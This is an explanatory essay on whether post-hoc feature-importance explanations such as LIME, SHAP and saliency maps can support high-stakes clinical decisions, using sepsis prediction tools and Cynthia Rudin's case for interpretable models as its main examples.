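# Can post-hoc feature-importance explanations support high-stakes clinical decisions?

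## What a feature-importance explanation is and how it is computed

Feature-importance explanations are lists or pictures that show which information about a patient weighed most in a computer model's prediction. Hospitals use predictive models to estimate, among other things, the chance that a patient is developing sepsis, a disordered response to infection that damages the organs. Many of these models combine hundreds of decision trees or many thousands of numerical weights, so nobody can read one and follow how it gets from a patient's record to a risk estimate. Separate software therefore works out which inputs mattered most, and the screen shows these next to the risk estimate.

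In two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health, a nurse reads that list. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a neural network that uses vital signs, laboratory values, age, sex, other illnesses and medications to estimate the risk of sepsis within the next four hours. If the risk is above a threshold when the nurse opens the chart, an alert appears with "the model's top reasons". The nurse then records that there is no suspicion of infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify the doctor immediately. Doctors order another product, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, much as they would a blood test, and the result comes with a display of the measurements that contributed most to it. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical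 Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, with up to 22 inputs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2024.

Some explanations give a number for each factor in a prediction. In *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis*, a study of intensive-care patients, the model estimated one patient's chance of dying in hospital at 0.84. The explanation attributed 0.31 of that to a very high ratio of C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) to albumin (a blood protein).

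Can a doctor or nurse safely rely on such a list when a wrong decision could kill a patient? Supporters hope that clinicians who see the reasons will notice when they make no medical sense and overrule the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should instead use models that people can understand directly. To judge between these positions, we need to know what the 0.31 measures, which depends on how the software calculates it.

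### Explaining a model and explaining a disease

An interpretable model has a form simple enough for people to see how it reaches each prediction. One example is a clinical risk score that a doctor can add up by hand, with points for factors such as age and a fast pulse. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) classify logistic regression, decision trees and rule lists as interpretable models.

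A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its maker keeps it secret. Its predictions need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the model is trained. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) write, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", but a complex model has to be explained with a simpler approximation. That approximation may misrepresent the model, and the model's prediction may itself be wrong, so a clinician has reason to question both.

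A feature-importance explanation describes the model, not the illness, even when it is perfectly accurate. If lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, ranks first in a sepsis model, the model's output depends heavily on the recorded lactate value. This does not mean that lactate caused the sepsis or that lowering it would help the patient. Researchers who use these methods often give this warning. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, cautions that the high importance of embryo quality is no evidence that improving it would change the chance of a live birth. An input may also stand in for something that nobody measured.

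A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, so an order for antibiotics predicts sepsis well. A model with access to orders could accurately list "antibiotics ordered" as the top reason for its prediction, but the nurse would learn only what the doctor already suspected. Watson and colleagues explain that the makers of the ImmunoScore left treatments and subjective assessments out of its inputs mainly so that the model would generalize better to new patients.

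### LIME

A feature-importance explanation, or feature attribution, is a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a number for its share in one prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), one of the two best-known ways to compute these numbers. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only needs to send cases to the model and get predictions back, without access to the model's internals.

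The software starts from the patient in question and makes several thousand altered copies of the record, each with a random selection of the findings switched off. It runs every copy through the black box and notes the predicted risk. Then it gives each copy a weight: copies that closely resemble the real patient count for much, distant ones for little. Finally it fits a linear equation to the weighted results, and the coefficients of that equation are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

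$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $x$ is the patient, $z$ is an altered copy of the patient, and $z'$ is the same copy written as a row of ones and zeros, with one for each finding present and zero for each finding switched off. $D$ is the distance between copy and patient, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. $\Omega$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of findings in the equation, because a reader cannot interpret an equation with hundreds of terms, even if each term is simple.

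Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the result with a model that predicts a patient has flu. The list shows sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor uses the list to decide whether to trust the prediction. They also showed that such lists can reveal flaws that an accuracy figure alone does not. A text classifier distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy, but LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheist group.

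The equation holds only for cases close to the one patient. A finding that matters for most patients may have a small coefficient here, and one that rarely matters may have a large coefficient. If the black box's output curves sharply even close to the patient, no straight line fits it well, and the coefficients describe the black box badly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that the software can estimate how good the fit is and show the user that estimate.

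### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced a year later, borrows its rule from game theory. Several players together earn a sum of money; how should they divide it, given that some of them are worth more in combination than alone? The mathematician Lloyd Shapley's answer was to let the players join one at a time, credit each with the amount by which the total rises on joining, and average over every possible order of joining. In SHAP the players are the inputs and the sum is the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a starting value. The share of input $i$ is

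$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ runs through every group of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the group $S$ comes before $i$.

In an invented example of the rule, a sepsis model with two inputs gives a risk of 0.05 to a patient with neither high lactate nor old age, 0.20 to one with high lactate only, 0.10 to one with old age only, and 0.45 to one with both. The risk for an old patient with high lactate is therefore 0.40 above the starting value of 0.05, and the two findings can be added in either order.

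| Order (invented example) | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first, then age | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |
| Age first, then lactate | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

SHAP assigns 0.25 to lactate and 0.15 to age, which add up to the 0.40 rise in predicted risk. The order in which the findings are added matters because they reinforce each other. High lactate raises the predicted risk by 0.15 in a young patient and by 0.35 in an old one. SHAP splits the extra 0.20 evenly between the two findings, so lactate gets 0.25 even though high lactate does not raise the model's risk estimate by that amount for any patient.

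Values can also be negative. Padmanabhan and colleagues give the example of a patient whose risk is 15%, compared with an average of 10%. Age adds two percentage points, blood pressure adds four, and current medication subtracts one.

Lundberg and Lee use a theorem to justify choosing this rule over any other. They require three properties: the shares must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get nothing, and if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's share must not fall. Among explanations that add up one number per input, only the Shapley values have all three. LIME's explanations also add up one number per input, but LIME sets its weights by a rule of thumb, and its shares need not add up to the prediction.

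Suppose LIME is applied to the four invented figures and weights each combination by its closeness to the patient, halving the weight for every finding switched off. The best-fitting line then gives lactate 0.28 and age 0.18, with a starting value of −0.04, which is not a possible risk. The line gives this patient a risk of 0.43, while the model's own output is 0.45. The model, the patient and the order of the list are the same as before, but the values for lactate and age differ. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make LIME's regression return the Shapley values exactly. These weights force the line through the two end points, 0.05 and 0.45, and the result is again 0.25 for lactate and 0.15 for age.

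With two inputs, a person can do the sum by hand, but the number of groups doubles with each added input. For the ImmunoScore's 22 inputs, the exact formula goes through 2,097,152 groups for each input. Some types of model have shortcuts. In a linear model with independent inputs, for example, an input's share is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average. For an arbitrary black box, the software samples some of the groups and estimates the rest.

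A finished model usually needs a value for every input, so SHAP cannot simply run it with "only the inputs in $S$". When lactate is missing from $S$, SHAP takes values from background data, a set of reference patients. It puts in each reference patient's lactate in turn, runs the model each time and averages the predictions. In the invented example, the starting value was 0.05 because the reference patients were young and had normal lactate; other reference patients would have produced other shares. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 100 reference patients or customers for each explanation, the number common in SHAP's own tutorials, and at most 1,024 groups of inputs in one of the two estimators they tried. Because the reference patients and groups of inputs are chosen at random, a second run on the same patient may return a different list.

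### Saliency maps

A chest X-ray has no lactate or age to list. Its inputs are pixels, and an attribution takes the form of a saliency map, a heat map that the software lays over the image. The oldest kind for modern neural networks comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. A network for image recognition gives each possible label a score, say a score for pneumonia. The method computes the derivative of that score with respect to every pixel, that is, how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network delivers all the derivatives at once:

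$$w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0},$$

with $S_c$ the score for label $c$ and $I_0$ the image. Each pixel then gets the size of its derivative as its heat. The reasoning resembles LIME's, since close to the given image a straight line approximates the network, and the slopes of that line show which pixels matter. But a slope answers a narrower question than a doctor is likely to have in mind. It gives the effect of a slight change in a pixel, which is different from the share of the pixel in the score. And because the map keeps only the size of the slope, a hot spot may be a place where more brightness would make pneumonia less likely.

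Pixel-level maps are sharp but tend to look alike whatever the label. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" and the map for "dog" were nearly identical, as Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, showed with a close relative of the method. Their alternative, Grad-CAM, works further inside the network. The late layers of an image network consist of feature maps, coarse grids in which each cell records how strongly some learned pattern is present in that part of the image. Grad-CAM computes the derivative of the label's score with respect to every cell of these grids and averages the derivatives over each grid, which gives the grid one weight:

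$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big).$$

$A^k$ is the $k$-th grid, $Z$ is its number of cells, and $y^c$ is the score. The method multiplies each grid by its weight, adds up the results cell by cell, and sets every negative total to zero (the ReLU step). It then stretches the resulting grid to cover the image.

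Both steps affect what a radiologist sees. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14 cells. On a chest film 35 centimetres wide, each cell is 2.5 centimetres across, so a smooth glow around a small nodule comes from stretching the grid, not from any precision in the method. Setting the negative totals to zero removes every region that counts as evidence against the finding. LIME and SHAP lists keep such evidence, such as the patient's lack of fatigue in the earlier example.

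### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two of the qualities that make an explanation good, which the literature had long conflated. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to the reader, who in a hospital is the clinician. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by four FDA scientists, applies the distinction to medical devices and calls faithfulness "fidelity".

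Their illustration is a model that is supposed to find tumours but tells sick from healthy patients by the patient information in the background of the image. A heat map that highlights the background is faithful, because the model gets its answer from there, but it is implausible, and any radiologist would rightly object to it. If a different method produced a heat map for the same model and image that highlighted the tumour, that map would be plausible but unfaithful. The radiologist would accept it, and the fault in the model would remain. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example was a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending, but the same reasoning applies to a hospital.

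A clinician therefore cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it. Anyone who knew the model well enough to see that an explanation misdescribes it would not need the explanation. Approval from a panel of doctors measures plausibility, and so does the overlap between a heat map and a radiologist's outline. Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

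Lago and colleagues propose testing explanation methods for stability, then plausibility, then fidelity, and only then in a trial with clinicians. This order saves clinicians' time, but if the model itself is at fault, a faithful method will fail the plausibility test because it exposes the fault, as happened with the highlighted background. They also say that plausibility and fidelity need separate evaluation, which seems safer advice than the fixed order.

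Researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), written about language models, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. SHAP's explanation of the invented sepsis model does poorly by that standard. Suppose a second model gives 0.05 with neither finding, 0.30 with high lactate only, 0.20 with old age only and 0.45 with both. For the old patient with high lactate, SHAP returns the same list as before, 0.25 and 0.15. A young patient with high lactate gets a risk of 0.20 from the first model and 0.30 from the second, and nobody could tell from the list which to expect. Yet in both cases the shares add up exactly to the prediction, which would earn a perfect score on another criterion. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026)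 starts from such conflicts, where published criteria rank the same explanations differently. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation of a complex model would be completely faithful, since any approximation loses something. They asked for a way to measure degrees of faithfulness, so that people could tell when a method is faithful enough for a given use.

Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input barely changes or when the method runs again. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, gave the first half of this a number. For a patient $x$, look among all slightly different patients $x'$ for the one whose explanation $e$ differs most in proportion to the difference between the patients:

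$$\hat L(x)=\max_{x'\ \text{near}\ x}\frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

A large ratio means that a trivial change, such as a temperature of 38.5 instead of 38.4, can greatly change the list of important features. No particular value counts as good, so the ratio is used to compare methods. An explanation can be stable without being faithful. Software that printed "lactate, age" for every patient, regardless of the model, would be perfectly stable. The two goals can also conflict. If the model behaves very differently for two nearly identical patients, a faithful explanation must differ between them too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought the right choice depends on the purpose, because someone looking for faults in a model wants to see those differences, whereas someone trying to learn about the illness wants the explanation to keep to what is stable.

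### AUC

To describe how well a model predicts, which none of these terms does, medical studies most often report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of sick patients the model flags against the share of healthy patients it flags by mistake, for every possible alarm threshold. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing yields an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking yields 1. In Watson and colleagues' comparison of 6,027 patients, the ImmunoScore had an AUC of 0.82 for sepsis, compared with 0.72 for SOFA, a standard score of organ failure.

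A model can have a high AUC even if most of its alarms are false. COMPOSER's AUC is between 0.938 and 0.945 in emergency departments, but Boussina and colleagues report that in earlier work only 20.1% of its alerts were correct at the threshold that catches 80% of sepsis cases. This happens because few emergency patients have sepsis. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 20 of them with sepsis, a model that flags 80% of the patients with sepsis and 6.5% of the others would raise 16 true alarms and 64 false ones. If 350 of the 1,000 had sepsis, the same model would raise 280 true alarms and 42 false ones. Sepsis was about that common in Watson and colleagues' study, where a doctor had already suspected a serious infection in every patient and 35.2% turned out to have sepsis.

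The AUC also depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Halving every predicted risk leaves the AUC unchanged, so a patient with a predicted risk of 0.45 may belong to a group in which far fewer, or far more, than 45 in 100 develop sepsis. SHAP would divide the 0.45 among the features in the same way whether or not it matched the group's actual rate.

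## Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes, and the replies

LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are used to explain models that people can't interpret directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) asked why anyone should use such models for high-stakes decisions. The paper was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. Most of its examples come from American criminal courts, but Rudin also applies the argument to medicine, and writers on hospital software have been responding to it since.

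Rudin gives five reasons against explaining black boxes. Black boxes are often no more accurate than interpretable models. An explanation cannot be fully faithful to its black box, and it may leave out so much that it is useless. Black boxes are hard to combine with information that isn't in the database. A hospital that adds an explanation also has two models to debug instead of one.

Some of Rudin's critics defend post-hoc explanations. Others share her low opinion of them but want clinical trials rather than interpretable models.

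### Is the black box more accurate?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. This matters because if black boxes predicted much better, patients might do best with them even if the explanations were poor. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, which in a hospital would include age, lactate or the number of earlier admissions. She says that with such data, logistic regression or a short list of rules often does about as well as a neural network once someone has prepared the inputs carefully. Interpreting the model can even raise accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

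Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. CORELS, a program that Rudin helped to develop, produced a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The model and COMPAS had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

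CORELS looks for the rule list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f \text{ misclassifies person } i\big]+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{size}(f),$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the training data, the size is the number of rules, and $\lambda$ is the price of a rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least ten people in every thousand to earn its place. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the program uses theorems to rule out most of them in advance. It solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

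Why should an interpretable model that matches the black box exist in the first place? Rudin's answer is the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\{f : L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}.$$

Here $L$ is the error, $f^*$ is the best model and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap in error that still counts as close. With data from a limited number of patients, analysts cannot tell which model is best, so the set is often large. A larger and more varied set is more likely to contain a simple model. Rudin presented this as a theory that still needed support, and her evidence was that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. The theory gives developers a good reason to look for a simple model, but it does not guarantee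 that one exists for a particular hospital's data or that the hospital's analysts could find it. Rudin admits that the search can require heavy computation and expertise that many organisations lack.

Rudin has not softened her position. INFORMS (2026), which hosted her keynote lecture in April 2026, reports her argument that the trade-off is "often simply wrong", and that the existence of many equally good models lets people choose a simple one. An interview published that August, AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), has "why we don't need black boxes" in its full title. In the original paper, she allowed that some application might need a complete black box, though she had not yet come across one.

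Images are the hardest case for Rudin. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, points out that the studies in which software first matched medical experts at reading images all used deep learning, and he doubts that a decision tree could replace such a network. Rudin's alternative is a network that compares parts of a new image with typical parts of its training images. It might match a bird's head to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network adds up these similarities to reach its answer, so they are part of the actual computation. A version for breast X-rays, which Rudin developed with Barnett and others, highlights the margin of a lump and compares it with margins from its training images.

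Grote likes this approach but finds the evidence thin. The breast model did somewhat worse than radiologists, and he could not tell how it compared with an unrestricted network. He also asks why a heat map from a network's last layers should count as interpretable if one from a separate program does not. Rudin can reply that her network's output depends on the comparisons, whereas a post-hoc map has no effect on the output. But the earlier layers, which determine what counts as similar, are as hard to interpret as those of any other network, so a radiologist can see which two lumps the model matched but not why it treated them as similar.

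### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched the black box in every case, it would be equivalent to the black box, and the hospital could use the explanation instead. So if the hospital still needs the black box, the explanation must differ from it in some cases.

Rudin's argument works for one kind of explanation, a second model meant to reproduce the outputs of the first. It does not work for a statement about part of the model's behaviour. In the invented sepsis model with two inputs, high lactate raises a young patient's predicted risk from 0.05 to 0.20. That statement is true, but it could not replace the model because it leaves out old patients. Rudin's argument shows that a useful explanation has to be incomplete, but an incomplete explanation can still be true.

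It may still mislead some readers. A doctor might think SHAP's 0.25 for lactate means that the old patient's estimate would fall by 0.25 if their lactate were normal, when it would fall by 0.35.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends approximations more broadly. It argues that scientists learn from idealised models they know to be false, and that people trust experts whose explanations do not retrace the thinking behind their judgements. If an approximation lets a doctor predict how the black box's output will change with the inputs, the doctor understands something about the black box. This is a fair answer to the claim that every approximation is worthless, but it supports only explanations that allow such predictions, and a given explanation may not.

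Rudin gives a more troubling example, in which an explanation reproduces the outputs for the wrong reasons. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, and COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. A linear model would fit such a score imperfectly, and including race could then compensate for some of the error.

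The same could happen in a hospital. If a model relies on lactate, and patients with high lactate tend to have low blood pressure, an explanation based on blood pressure might reproduce most of the model's outputs and lead the doctor to check the wrong measurement. SHAP has some protection against this because it runs the model on altered cases, and an input that the model ignores gets a share of zero. ProPublica could not run COMPAS this way because it had only the recorded scores.

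Rudin prefers to call such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". The change would be easy to make, and a nurse who reads "trend" is less likely to assume that the list describes the model's calculation.

### From "sometimes wrong" to "cannot be trusted"

Rudin imagines an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. She argues that nobody can trust its explanations, since 10% of them are wrong, and concludes that nobody can trust the black box either. Both conclusions require further assumptions.

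Clinicians constantly use information that is sometimes wrong. They can do so safely if they know roughly how often it is wrong and can check a doubtful result. Whether they can safely use an explanation depends on whether anyone can find its errors before acting on them.

In Rudin's example, software can detect where the explanation model disagrees with the black box. If they disagree on 100 of 1,000 patients, the software can find those patients by running both models on everyone, then withhold their explanations. The other 900 explanations are a greater worry, because some may name the wrong inputs even though the outputs agree, as ProPublica's explanation of COMPAS may have done. If 50 of them do, comparing outputs will not reveal which, and all 900 will look equally sound to the doctor. Rudin's distrust is therefore justified whenever a decision depends on the stated reason.

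In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) answer seven common criticisms of explanations, including that they are unreliable. They write that every technology fails at times but can still be useful if people know how it fails and how to counter the effects. This is the right condition, but their answer to another criticism shows that it can rarely be met. They concede that there is no obvious ground truth for judging an explanation and that researchers still have to work out how to test reliability. They mention methods that estimate the uncertainty of Shapley values, which can show a doctor that a value is imprecise, but a precise value can still be misleading. They also advise using a simple interpretable model whenever possible, which is closer to Rudin's position than their title suggests.

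Rudin sets a higher standard, writing that unless we know "for certain" that an explanation is correct, we cannot know whether to trust it or the black box. Few medical tests would meet that standard. A hospital could reasonably accept explanations that are sometimes wrong if it knew how often they were wrong for patients like its own and had a second source of information for doubtful cases.

Rudin's inference from an untrustworthy explanation to an untrustworthy black box is even weaker, because a bad explanation is no evidence that the model predicts badly. The hospital can count how often the predictions come true, and the count will be the same whether or not the screen shows a list of reasons. Without a trustworthy explanation, clinicians lose one way of checking an individual prediction. Whether they can manage without it depends on how much the hospital can establish by counting correct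 predictions.

### What an explanation leaves out

An explanation can be correct but useless. Rudin's example is a photograph of a dog for which the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see that the map for a wrong label would look just as convincing. Grote writes that saliency maps "tell clinicians where to look but not what to see". When a map highlights an unexpected region, the clinician cannot tell whether the model has picked up an artefact or a real sign of disease that doctors have overlooked.

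In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) think that explanations can help people study a model's behaviour across many cases but are unlikely to help a doctor decide about an individual patient. Someone looking at a single explanation often cannot judge whether it is sensible and falls back on intuition. They also distinguish explaining a prediction from justifying it, since an account of how a model reached its output does not show that the output is true. This distinction applies to interpretable models too, because a doctor can follow every step of a points score and still have no reason to believe its result until someone has tested it on patients.

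Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mostly to images, because a single pixel has no medical meaning and nobody can tell whether the network recognised the kidney that the doctor sees in the highlighted area. A glucose value, by contrast, has a clear meaning. If an explanation shows that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless when the doctor finds it worrying, the doctor may decide not to trust that prediction.

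This is the strongest argument for the lists that sepsis software displays, but it holds only if the list is faithful to the model. If the model did take the worrying result into account but the explanation failed to show it, the doctor would overrule a sound prediction because of a fault in the explanation. Even a faithful list may not show how the inputs work together, as with the two invented sepsis models that had identical SHAP lists.

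Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), use the term "ersatz understanding" for the confidence that such lists can create. A reader given a plausible reason builds a story around it, feels that the model has become clearer and grows more confident, although the reason may have little to do with the model's calculation. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring illustrate the danger with a manager who cites a tight budget when rejecting new equipment but really fears for their own position. The budget may be a good reason to refuse, but anyone who believes it was the manager's reason will wrongly expect a different decision when money becomes available.

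A clinician could test a risk model by changing the lactate value and seeing whether the estimate moves. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users request outputs for altered inputs or with additional data. These outputs come from the black box itself, so no approximation can distort them. The clinician still has to choose which values to change, and some combinations may describe patients who could not exist.

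Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that users are misled by explanations that confirm what they already believe. They compare this with p-values, which researchers often misunderstand without anyone concluding that science should give up significance tests. They recommend better training and better screen design, with different explanations for developers, regulators and doctors. Training can teach a nurse that a large SHAP value does not identify the cause of an illness, but not how to spot an unfaithful list of features that looks medically sensible.

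### Facts outside the database, and two models to debug

COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. Doctors face the same difficulty when they have seen something that is not in the record. The makers of the Sepsis ImmunoScore left subjective assessments out of its inputs, so a doctor who thinks a patient looks much sicker than the numbers suggest has to decide how far to raise the estimate.

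An interpretable model helps with part of this, because the doctor can see which facts it has counted and avoid counting them twice. But a maker can publish a list of inputs without making the model interpretable, and judges could see from that list alone that the seriousness of the crime is missing. A points score also doesn't show how many points to add for a sign that its makers never measured. Much of the trouble with COMPAS comes from secrecy, as Rudin acknowledges when she says that it would probably be an interpretable model if its makers published it. Publishing a neural network with millions of weights would not make it interpretable.

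Rudin's warning about human error applies equally to interpretable models, because the problem comes from the number of inputs and the way they are entered. If people enter 130 factors by hand and get each one wrong 1% of the time, more than half of the forms will contain an error (73% if the errors are independent). For a model with 22 inputs, like the ImmunoScore, the figure would be about 20%. Rudin's method does help indirectly, because it penalizes every extra rule and so tends to produce models that need fewer facts.

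Adding an explanation does create a second component that can fail. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a fault that the researchers caught while developing their comparison. They now run an automatic check that LIME gives a positive coefficient to an input known to raise the black box's output. If a hospital's explanation software had its signs reversed, clinicians would see evidence for an illness presented as evidence against it, while the risk estimates stayed correct.

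Rudin concedes that explanations can also expose faults in the black box. She cites a pneumonia network that had picked up on the word "portable" in chest X-rays, which indicates the type of machine and not the state of the lungs. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have kept this from going unnoticed. But this applies to developers, who can examine hundreds of images and test a suspicion before the model reaches any patient, which a doctor with one X-ray and one heat map cannot do.

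### Is proven reliability enough?

The philosopher Alex John London rejected the demand for understanding in 2019. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard summarise his case before arguing against it in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that patients need evidence that a treatment works, and that choosing a less accurate model puts them at risk. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is proof of some compensating benefit.

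Medical history gives this argument some support. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the disease from returning. The theory made sense to them, but clinical trials eventually showed it was wrong. A clinician who accepts a model's prediction because its explanation sounds medically right could make a similar mistake.

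London's reply does not answer much of Rudin's criticism. He does not need explanations to be faithful, because he would rely on trials instead, and he disagrees with Rudin only where the interpretable model is less accurate. Ghassemi and colleagues likewise recommend thorough validation, both on the developers' own data and elsewhere, and advise against requiring explanations. Babic and colleagues want well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. They observe that many physicians know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe and reasonably rely on the FDA's approval. By their account, though, the FDA had cleared most AI devices up to 2021 because they resembled products already on the market, usually without a clinical trial, so the safeguard meant to replace explanations was often missing.

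Grote thinks the comparison with drugs fails when a model moves to a new hospital. If a drug trial includes the relevant groups of patients, doctors can often expect the drug to work similarly elsewhere. But a model may fail at another hospital in the same city because the staff label data differently or use other cameras. In Thailand, an eye-disease model could not grade many photographs because they were taken in poor lighting, although it had outperformed specialists during development.

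This is a serious objection to relying on a single trial, but it less clearly supports interpretable models, which also lose accuracy when patients or equipment change. With an interpretable model, though, a reader may notice beforehand that it depends on something specific to one hospital. Grote himself says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance elsewhere. A defender of London's view could ask each hospital to test the model on its own patients and keep monitoring the results.

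Hatherley and colleagues dispute the assumption that better predictions mean healthier patients. A prediction helps patients only if doctors act on it, and doctors may ignore a system they do not understand. Suppose, using invented figures, that a black box detects 85 of 100 sepsis cases and an interpretable model detects 80. If doctors act on 70% of the black box's correct alarms and 80% of the other model's, about 60 patients benefit from the first and 64 from the second. Only experiments with clinicians can show whether doctors behave this way. The argument works better against people who judge a model by its AUC alone than against London. Grote credits him with insisting that trials measure what happens to patients, and such a trial would reveal that doctors were ignoring the alarms.

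Cinà and colleagues think explanations and trials can be used together. Trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation might reveal that a model is medically implausible before anyone pays for a trial. They also question the comparison with drugs, because hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines and expect them to know something about how the machines can fail. But operators learn about those failures from engineers who understand the machine. For a black box, that knowledge would have to come from tests of the model or from explanations whose reliability is in doubt.

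A trial measures average results, so it cannot answer every question a doctor has about one patient. Whether a black box is acceptable may depend on how much the software does on its own. In a 2025 review of both sides of the debate, Blackman finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. When a clinician can examine the patient and order another test, the prediction is one piece of evidence among several, a check that is missing when software acts alone.

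### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin's conclusion is narrower than her paper's title. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box when such a model exists could then count as false advertising. To make up for lost licence fees, a developer could receive a lump sum for an interpretable model and release it to the public. She warns that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from working on useful products.

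Rudin's weaker proposal would let companies introduce black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Hospitals could then see how much accuracy, if any, they would gain by accepting a black box. Companies would have to try interpretable methods, but those that wanted to sell a black box would have little reason to try hard. A comparison by an independent group with access to the data could be more credible.

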